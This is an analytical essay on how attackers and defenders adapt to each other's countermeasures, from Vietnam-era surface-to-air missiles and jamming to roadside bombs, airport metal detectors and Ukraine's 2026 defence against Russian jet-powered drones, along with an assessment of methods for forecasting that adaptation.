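The United States had years of warning about the SA-2. The missile first appeared in 1957 and shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. General William Momyer, who commanded the US Seventh Air Force in Vietnam, wrote that work on jammers for fighters began only in the autumn of 1961, because fighter pilots were slow to accept that speed and manoeuvre would not be enough to protect them. After an SA-2 first shot down an American aircraft over Vietnam in 1965, the Wild Weasel aircraft took four months to reach combat, and reliable jamming pods took about a year and a half.

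Political limits also gave North Vietnam time. American reconnaissance found the first launch site under construction in early April 1965, more than three months before the first loss, but civilian leaders in Washington would not allow an attack. They feared killing Soviet personnel and widening the war, and one senior official believed that North Vietnam would never fire the missiles. As each missile became less likely to succeed, the defence grew from one missile battalion in 1965 to 25 in 1966, an expansion the Americans might have slowed.

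The rules changed again in 1968, when President Johnson stopped the bombing of the most heavily defended region in the spring and of the whole North in the autumn. The 1968 figure of 107 missiles per aircraft is only roughly comparable with the 1967 figure, because the air war was moving away from the areas the missiles defended.

*Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White, 2014) uses loss records to measure the whole defence, including guns and fighters. The Americans flew 591 sorties per aircraft lost in 1967 and 777 during Linebacker I in 1972. An earlier historian, John T. Smith, had found a fall from 650 to 555. White's result seems more reliable because it uses reports declassified since Smith's work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of jamming, since laser-guided bombs let pilots attack from above the reach of most of the smaller guns and meant that fewer aircraft had to return to the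 same target.

White's figures also cast doubt on the table's entry for Linebacker I. If missiles caused 29% of 95 losses, they shot down about 28 aircraft, not the 46 that Werrell reports. The 2,750 missiles fired would then average almost 100 per aircraft shot down, instead of 60. Werrell's 46 may cover a longer period or a wider area.

Shortages affected the end of the campaign. President Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, a step Johnson had refused to take, and bombing cut the railways from China. According to White, the campaign's last loss to an SA-2 was on 6 October 1972, and the lull that followed was due to a lack of missiles.

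### Eleven nights in December 1972

In Linebacker II, North Vietnamese missile crews faced large numbers of B-52s, the type of aircraft the SA-2 was built to hit. The bombers attacked Hanoi by the same route on three successive nights and made the same sharp turn after dropping their bombs. The crews fired salvos at the turn, where banking weakened the bombers' jamming. They kept their guidance radars off until the last five to ten seconds and used another radar whose frequency the Americans could neither receive nor jam. The Americans lost nine B-52s, about 3% of sorties.

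Planners then varied the routes, heights and times. They also spread chaff (foil strips, which the British had called Window) over a wider area, so that it covered 85% of the bombers when they released their bombs, up from 15%. The Americans lost six B-52s on the remaining eight nights, or about 1.5% of sorties. The new tactics probably explain much of the improvement, but the bombers also stayed away from Hanoi for several nights, and North Vietnam had no missiles left by 29 December.

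The losses on the first three nights are a better test of jamming, because the B-52G and B-52D had much the same routes, targets and missile crews. The Americans lost aircraft on 4.9% of sorties by the newer B-52G, half of which lacked upgraded jammers, and on 1.6% of sorties by the older but better equipped B-52D.

### The SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

Egypt and Syria had a newer Soviet missile, the SA-6, when they attacked Israel in October 1973. It travelled on a tracked vehicle, so it was harder to find than an SA-2, and its radar used frequencies that Israel's jammers did not cover. Observers first saw the missile in 1967, but nobody had seen it in combat before the war. Israel was also overconfident. After receiving American jamming pods in 1970, its air force had destroyed three quarters of Egypt's early-warning radars within three months, and at one point it removed jammers from its aircraft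 to make them faster and cheaper to run.

Israel lost between 78 and 90 aircraft in the first week. Werrell cites a US Army study that attributed 81 of Israel's 109 losses in the war to ground defences: 40 to the larger missiles, 31 to guns, four to shoulder-fired missiles, and six to guns and missiles together.

Yet Israel lost aircraft on only about 1% of its sorties in 1973, compared with 4% in its quick victory of 1967. The rate was lower partly because, after the first losses, Israeli pilots for a time stopped flying within 10 to 15 miles of the Suez Canal, where Egypt's missiles were. A defence can therefore succeed by keeping aircraft away, even as the loss rate falls.

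Israel regained its freedom to fly mainly by destroying the missile batteries, though jammers and flares helped. Its aircraft destroyed half of Syria's batteries in four days, and Syria ran out of SA-6 missiles. On the Egyptian front, the army destroyed many of the batteries, which had little defence against tanks. Israeli troops crossed the canal on 16 October, ten days into the war, and by one account a single armoured division destroyed 34 batteries.

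The Arab crews had more trouble telling aircraft apart than detecting them. Their missiles shot down 39 to 44 Israeli aircraft and 45 to 58 from their own side. If each aircraft shot down counts as an alarm, their precision was 40% to 49%, and errors like these did not require jamming.

Nine years later, Israel faced the SA-6 again in Lebanon's Bekaa valley. Syria had moved 19 missile batteries there in late April 1981, so Israel had more than 13 months to study them before it attacked on 9 June 1982. Israel sent drones ahead as decoys, and the Syrian crews turned on their radars to track them. Israeli aircraft recorded the radars' positions and frequencies and immediately sent this information to the units that would jam or attack the radars. By the end of the day, Israel had destroyed 17 batteries and severely damaged the other two. Over the whole campaign, it lost three to six aircraft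 and destroyed 80 to 90 Syrian ones.

Syria had had as many years to prepare, and had increased its batteries from 30 to 80. But its crews in the valley had not dug in, had placed their radars badly, and lit smoke screens that guided Israeli pilots to their positions. It is unclear how much of the result came from those mistakes, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the change since 1973 to the missile becoming less effective.

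### Jammers against roadside bombs

In Iraq, jammers could block the radio signals that set off some roadside bombs, though they did not detect the bombs. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry, found that radio-controlled bombs were the most common type from 2003 to mid-2005. A radio trigger let the attacker choose when to detonate the bomb from a safe distance. Jammers made these triggers less reliable, but they were scarce at first, and a British general reported in 2004 that his forces had far fewer jammers than they needed.

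The insurgents first responded to jamming by changing frequencies. According to Atkinson's *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (2007), American specialists in early 2006 were keeping a vast spreadsheet of the frequencies they had found in use. In some areas 70% of roadside bombs were still radio-controlled, and these caused more than half of American combat deaths. Years of jamming had therefore not yet driven the attackers away from radio. StrategyPage's *Roadside Frustration* (2011) reports that by 2011 attackers set off most bombs through a wire, but it seems to describe Afghanistan, so the difference from 2006 may partly reflect the change of country.

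The alternatives to radio triggers had other drawbacks for the attackers. A wire leads back to the person holding the switch, and StrategyPage reports that more attackers were killed as a result. A pressure plate needs nobody nearby, but it cannot distinguish a military vehicle from a family car, and civilian deaths reduced public support for the Taliban. Attackers had little reason to accept these drawbacks unless jamming had made radio unreliable. In Afghanistan they also used pressure-triggered bombs with almost no metal, according to the Lexington Institute, an American defence think tank. Those bombs would defeat a metal detector as well as a jammer.

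The Congressional Research Service (2005) found that insurgents had built more powerful bombs, apparently because the Americans were using more heavily armoured vehicles.

Figures for the defence's overall performance do not agree closely. StrategyPage's *The Decline Of The IED* (2011) puts the number of bombs per coalition casualty in Iraq at about five in 2006 and nine in 2008. War on the Rocks reports a rise from five to 20 over the war. It also reports that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan found and cleared 40% of bombs in the first months of each war and 60% by the end of 2011.

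This last figure is the closest in the record to a detection rate, although it omits bombs that were neither found nor exploded. Raising the share found from 40% to 60% would by itself cut the number left to explode by a third. If the count of bombs per casualty includes those that troops cleared, better searching alone would raise it from five to 7.5. Most of a rise to 20 would then have to come from armour, jamming and less effective bombs.

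Deaths also fell because there were fewer bombs. Roadside bombs killed 92 American troops in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008, according to Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards*. Deaths thus fell about eightfold, while on StrategyPage's figures the average bomb became less harmful by a factor of only 1.8 over roughly the same time. Fewer bombs must account for most of the difference. War on the Rocks notes that attacks began to fall steeply in June 2007, six months into an increase in American troops and in the month when Sunni tribesmen began working with them in larger numbers. Jammers can't be credited with deaths avoided because former insurgents stopped planting bombs.

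### Metal detectors and displaced attacks

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) is unusual among studies of airport screening because it looked for attacks that metal detectors might have shifted elsewhere. American airports introduced the detectors in January 1973, and earlier research had found far fewer hijackings afterward. Enders, an economist, explained the reasoning in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Terrorist groups have limited resources, so if one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they should switch to a similar kind that doesn't.

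Enders and Sandler counted transnational terrorist attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of all types and adds a term for the new policy. With two types and one quarter of memory, the equation for hijackings would be:

H(t) = a + b × H(t − 1) + c × K(t − 1) + d × D(t) + error

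H is the number of hijackings, K is the number of other attacks, and D is 0 before 1973 and 1 from then on. A second equation of the same form predicts K. The immediate effect of the detectors is d, while b and c determine how much it carries over into later quarters. If d were −5, b were 0.5 and c were 0, hijackings would be 5 lower in the first quarter, 7.5 lower in the second and eventually 10 lower. If the second equation showed that other attacks were eventually 6 a quarter higher, displacement would have cancelled 60% of the reduction in hijackings.

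Those numbers are invented, but Enders and Sandler found this pattern. After airports installed the detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade attacks (in which terrorists seize a building and hold hostages) increased. Someone who studied only hijackings would have overestimated the detectors' benefit.

The design has no comparison group, so the policy term includes the effects of any other lasting change that happened at about the same time. Airports posted police at the checkpoints along with the detectors, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Kidnappings and assassinations might also have increased for political reasons unrelated to airports.

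Later research supports the fall in hijackings more firmly than the displacement. *Testing a rational choice model* used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of a new attempt changes over time, and found that new hijackings became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. The same research programme, summarised in START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, drew on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003. It found that detectors did not reduce other kinds of attack, which is compatible with displacement but does not demonstrate it. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada concluded that detectors reduce hijackings and may displace terrorism, but that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

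Part of the disagreement may come from who was counted. Many hijackers of the period wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and airport metal detectors were unlikely to make them switch to assassination. Enders and Sandler counted only terrorists, who had other ways to pursue the same aims.

None of these studies measures how many weapons the detectors found. A machine that missed half of all guns could still prevent most hijackings if would-be hijackers expected to be caught. Incident counts can also be a misleading measure of the remaining harm. Sandler told the NSF, the American science funding agency, that attacking people instead of protected sites may have led to fewer incidents but more casualties.

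## Forecasts of adaptation compared with what happened

Analysts forecast adaptation mainly from past countermeasure cycles and from what they know of the adversary's plans. Both methods have produced good and bad forecasts, and the results depend heavily on which cases the analyst picks and what the forecast measures.

### Estimating the time to a countermeasure

The simplest method is to collect comparable cases, measure how long each countermeasure took, and use the median. Suppose that in July 2026 an analyst wanted to forecast how long Ukraine would need to regain a high interception rate against jet-powered drones. The table lists seven cases the analyst might use. Each time runs roughly from when a change began to hurt one side to when that side had a working countermeasure.

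| Change | Answer | Months | New equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil against German radar, 1943 | Running commentary and hunting by eye | 1 | No |
| Silenced DJI signal, 2022 | Built-in software that kept the signal on | 1 | No |
| Metox receiver, 1942 | Ten-centimetre radar | 7 | Yes |
| High-flying Shahed-type drones, 2025 | Interceptor drones and better coordination | 7 | Yes |
| SN-2 radar, 1943 | Longer foil | 9 | No |
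| SA-2 missile, 1965 | Jamming pods | 18 | Yes |
| Fibre-optic drones, 2024 | None that works everywhere | Over 23 | Yes |

The median of all seven cases is 7 months. An analyst who thought Ukraine could manage with its existing equipment would use only the three cases without new equipment and forecast one month. One who thought it needed new equipment would use the other four and forecast about a year. Leaving out the fibre-optic drone because nobody has yet countered it would lower that forecast from 12.5 months to 7. Omitting such cases makes the forecast too optimistic, because they tend to be the longest.

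By one measure, Ukraine took about five months to adapt to Russia's jet-powered drones. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of 2,730 such drones in September, and that its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more on 6 December. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports the General Staff's figure of 77% for a week in late November. The median of all seven cases was therefore quite close to Ukraine's five months.

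But 80% may be no better than the rate in July, which was about 79% by the mixture formula. It is also well below the 95% to 100% that Drapatyi gave for ordinary Shahed-type drones. If recovery means matching that rate, Ukraine hasn't recovered yet, and the one-year forecast could still prove to be the best.

### Progress curves

A progress curve forecasts a whole series of events instead of a single delay. Such curves come from manufacturing, where workers tend to make each unit faster than the one before. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied them to insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. They listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province, and fitted the intervals between these fatal days to the formula:

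τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If b is 0, they stay the same length. If b is 1, the tenth interval is a tenth as long as the first.

Johnson and colleagues explained the curve as the result of a race between the insurgents and the military. Each fatal day moves the insurgents' lead up or down by one step, like a coin toss. After n fatal days, the lead is typically √n steps from where it started. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them shrink as 1/√n, so b is 0.5. If the military cancels every advance, b is close to 0, and if it doesn't respond at all, b is about 1.

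In Afghanistan, the provinces with the longest first intervals also had the highest values of b:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25

This line accounted for about 90% of the variation in b, so Johnson and colleagues proposed using it to forecast attacks in a province where there had been only two fatal days. Suppose those two days were 100 days apart. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so b is 0.57. The tenth interval should then last 100 × 10^(−0.57), or 27 days, and the fiftieth 11 days. The table repeats the calculation for two other first intervals.

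| First interval | b | Tenth interval | Fiftieth interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 0.30 | 25 days | 16 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 27 days | 11 days |
| 200 days | 0.84 | 29 days | 7 days |

The forecast for the tenth interval hardly depends on the first interval, and all the curves cross between the twelfth and thirteenth intervals, at about 24 days. At that point the forecast depends only on the provinces that Johnson and colleagues used to fit the line. If a different set of provinces had changed the 1.25 to 1.05, the forecast for the fiftieth interval in the 100-day example would be 5 days instead of 11, and a change to 1.45 would make it 24 days.

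The close fit may also be partly an artefact of the fitting. When a researcher fits a falling line to scattered points, an error that makes the line steeper usually also raises its starting value. Some correlation between b and τ₁ would therefore appear even if the provinces had nothing in common.

The choice of provinces also introduces bias. Only about half had enough fatal days to fit a curve, so the line describes places where violence continued. A province might have two fatal days and then stay quiet, which the formula cannot forecast.

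Johnson and colleagues tested the formula on provinces they had left out of the fit. Even the worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude, which is respectable for a method that uses a single interval. But the real intervals tended to become longer than forecast as the war went on, and in Iraq they began to lengthen at about the time of the American troop increase, so b turned negative. Johnson and colleagues suggested restarting the count after such a shift, which can improve later forecasts but doesn't help predict the shift itself.

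*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the data covered only about 440 of at least 21,000 roadside bombs in Afghanistan and 1,200 of about 86,000 in Iraq. This makes the curve a poor measure of adaptation, though it does not invalidate a forecast of fatal days, since Johnson and colleagues did not try to predict the other bombs. Fatal days can become rarer because troops have better armour or because civilians stop helping the insurgents, and one of the critique's objections is that the model leaves civilians out.

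*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) compares this curve with Clauset's model, in which a terrorist group grows in proportion to its past attacks and b is always 1. If the first interval lasted 100 days, the fiftieth would last 2 days in Clauset's model and 14 in the coin-toss model. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that before a very deadly attack, intervals shortened over the first half of the sequence and lengthened over the second, a pattern that no single value of b can produce.

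An analyst could fit a progress curve to countermeasures in the drone war, but would first have to decide what counts as a countermeasure. Leaving out a single early event would change τ₁ and every forecast based on it.

### Forecasts about drones and drone defence

On 4 June 2026, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, warned that Russia planned to make half of its strike drones jet-powered (Kyiv Independent, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). An industry representative put the share that month at around 15% (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*), but the 350 jets counted in June were only 6% of all launches. Decoys explain part of this difference. If they made up about 40% of launches, as they did in December 2025 (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type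 UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*), jets were about 10% of the armed drones.

Syrskyi's warning was right. By October, jets made up about three fifths of the Shahed types launched. In the week of 22 to 28 November, their share was almost 60% even with decoys included, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). His warning gave no date, so its timing can't be scored.

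Extrapolating from the early growth would have done worse. With decoys included, jets rose from 6% of launches in June to 31% in July. A logistic curve through those two points would have put them at 75% in August and 95% in September, but they were only at 44% in November. A logistic curve suits a method that spreads by copying, whereas Russia had to build each jet. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated Russia's output at about 3,000 a month in August. Such an estimate was a better guide than the early growth.

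In May 2026, when Ukraine was stopping nearly 95% of Shahed-type drones, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, predicted that Russia would use more jets, fit electronic warfare equipment to its drones, and attack targets nearer the border (Euromaidan Press, *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception*). He was right about the jets. The air force suspected a shift toward the front line in June, which partly supports his forecast about targets. There is too little public information to judge the forecast about electronic warfare.

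These warnings cast doubt on the claim in *A war of drones*, by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, that Ukraine's political and military leaders had failed to anticipate the jets. Ukrainian intelligence had published a picture of the jet-powered Geran-3 in September 2025. An engineer told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had introduced the jets slowly enough to give developers warning, and that his team already had interceptor prototypes fast enough to engage them. Yet the first jet-powered interceptor entered service only on 21 August 2026, after Russia had launched 1,500 jets in a month. Texty is right that Ukraine was late, but Ukraine seems to have known about the threat and failed to order production in time. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found in September that the existing air defence system had not adapted easily to the faster drones.

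Knowing the adversary's plan doesn't always produce a good forecast. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX* that Russia planned to use 79,000 long-range drones in 2025 and had launched about 40,000 at civilian targets by the end of September. To meet the plan, it would have had to launch 13,000 a month for the rest of the year. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* counted 5,298 in October, and November and December were similar, so the year's total was about 55,000, or 70% of the plan. Some of the remaining drones may have been stored or sent to the front line, and the Monitor does not count those.

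Russia could reach its target share of jet drones by building fewer propeller drones, and total launches did fall that summer. But the target of 79,000 drones required much higher total production. A forecast based on an adversary's plan is therefore more reliable if the adversary can carry out the plan by switching existing resources.

Welsch also expected production to rise over the months after September 2025, but launches stayed below September's level until the end of the year. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* instead concluded that launches had leveled off at roughly 5,000 a month. That looked right for about half a year, until launches rose in the spring of 2026, reaching 7,503 in May. Welsch was right about the direction but expected the increase too early.

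In July 2026, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had promised to complete a layered air defence against drones across the whole country by November. Owl Insight reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month, but the ministry does not publish how many Ukraine launched, so outsiders cannot calculate an interception rate. Russia may have installed everything Belousov promised, but Ukraine was still hitting industrial targets, including a synthetic rubber plant in the Tula region in late November.

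A forecast can get the interception rate right and still predict harm poorly. The rate was about the same in October 2026 as a year earlier, but the United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths, as Fenbert reports. Missiles and glide bombs caused some of those deaths.

### Hiders and finders

Some analysts have gone much further and forecast that drones will overturn air defence. They argue that radars struggle to detect small drones that fly low and slowly, and that cheap drones can arrive in numbers that exhaust the defenders. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) replied that air warfare has been a contest between hiders and finders since the 1960s. An aircraft has almost no cover in the sky and can survive little damage, so it has to avoid detection. Defenders also have to hide, because a radar reveals its position when it transmits. The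 result still depends on each side's relative skill and equipment when drones are used.

Calcara and colleagues named three outcomes that would each support the idea of a revolution in air defence: drones suffering few losses, carrying out attacks over defended territory, or systematically destroying air defences. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that the evidence did not support the idea. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but Azerbaijan also used decoys to expose Armenian air defences and had extensive Turkish help. Armenia had no layered air defence and moved its troops in the open by day. When fog kept the drones away from the city of Shusha, Azerbaijani special forces took it on foot.

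The study covered drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, and Ukrainian pilots seem to agree with its conclusions about them. Lawfare, an American national security publication, applied the study's argument to Ukraine and quoted a pilot who put the chance of Russian defences shooting down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone, at 90%. This is one pilot's guess, but the pilot knew those defences.

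Small one-way drones are a harder case for Calcara and colleagues, because a high loss rate means little for a drone that is not meant to return. In October 2025, more than a thousand of Russia's long-range drones got through, many of them over defended territory. This meets the second condition for a revolution, if that condition is taken literally. But the interception rate rose by the following spring, fell when the jets arrived, and started rising again in the autumn. Ukraine could hardly have recovered twice if drones had made air defence obsolete. The theory of a continuing contest has therefore held up better than the test that Calcara and colleagues proposed for it.

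Writers who studied the later fighting still disagree about how much drones matter. Pettyjohn (2024) concluded in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war. Davis (2025) argued in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that the number of drones had changed it, and expected production to accelerate. Fried (2025) doubted in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that drones would dominate for long, because countermeasures were developing so quickly. Davis and Fried can both be right, because Russia launched far more drones in May 2026 than in the previous autumn, but fewer got through.

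Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that drones have revolutionised warfare. According to Meduza's headline, no army has found a weapon that stops them, which is much truer of fibre-optic drones than of propeller-driven Shaheds. *The drone revolution?* objects that the debate divides analysts too rigidly into believers and sceptics. Part of the disagreement seems to arise because writers have different drones in mind.

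Jet drones are also a poor fit for the idea of hiding and finding, because they rely on speed. Ukraine's main difficulty was catching them in time. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, describes a contest over reaction time, in which jet drones threaten the cheap part of the defence more than they threaten the missiles. Drapatyi's figures support this. F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, and the air force is short of air-to-air missiles. A better detector could give the defenders more time, but it could not make up for the missile shortage.

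*Fewer targets, more waves* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an October 2026 forecast by the Institute for the Study of War of how Russia would use that advantage. The institute expected Russia to use jets in its winter campaign against Ukraine's energy supply, which would partly free it to concentrate its missiles on fewer targets. Russia was attacking energy facilities by early December, but the winter has only begun.

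### Seven common assumptions

The assumption that future threats will resemble the test set failed badly for deepfakes, where open-source detectors did little better than guessing on circulating media. It held much better for machine-generated domain names, most of which a neural network still caught after six years. The assumption is safer when attackers have few ways to vary the threat. A new domain-generation algorithm still has to produce a short string of characters, while a new video generator can leave entirely different traces.

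Forecasts assume that adversaries will stay within what the sensor measures. The clearest counterexample is the fibre-optic drone, which is controlled by cable instead of radio, but most pilots kept using radio long after cables became available. The assumption holds as long as switching costs the attacker more than the losses it avoids. Forecasters can therefore watch the price of the alternative, which for fibre-optic drones fell sharply between 2022 and 2025.

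Forecasts of steady decline fit domain names more closely than the two military cases. Misses on domain names rose slightly each year. The patrols over the Bay of Biscay lost most of their effectiveness in a single month and later recovered. Ukraine's interception rate against jets fell from about 79% in July 2026 to 55% in September, then rose to 80% in December, so a straight line between the first and last figures would show almost no change. Many small, unrelated changes tend to average out, whereas one army that changes its equipment can cause a sudden drop.

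Propeller drones and decoys still made up about 40% of Russian launches in one week of late November 2026, contrary to the forecast that old threats disappear. Texty had reported in October that conventional attacks were increasing again. In that November week, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. If it had moved so many crews to the jets that it stopped only 80% of the older types instead of 91%, about 85 more of them would have got through. The V-1 faded away only after Allied troops captured its launch ramps. An old threat is likely to return if the adversary still has the means and the defender stops guarding against it.

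Not all adversaries adapt. Many applicants to an American master's programme made no apparent effort to disguise AI writing, though the admissions office ran no detector. Armies at war adapt far more reliably, since they learn from their losses that something is wrong and have the money to respond. Forecasts for civilian detectors should allow for many attackers who never change, but a few who do can cause most of the damage.

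Retraining was forecast to restore performance. It did so almost completely for webcam deepfake detection, but for Android malware detection, retraining on new labels every month recovered less than half of the lost F1. Retraining works when the sensor still records a difference between threats and harmless cases, and somebody can label enough examples in time.

The forecast that adaptation is slower than procurement has often been wrong. North Vietnam greatly expanded its missile defences while American fighters waited for reliable jamming pods. The defenders against the V-1 did better because they already had the right equipment in production. But attackers also have to procure new equipment. Russia began launching jets in large numbers about a year after the Geran-4 was first sighted, and Ukraine put its first jet-powered interceptor into service about 11 months after publishing a picture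 of the Geran-3. Ukraine could have used more of that year to prepare, as it could have with the Octopus interceptor in 2025.
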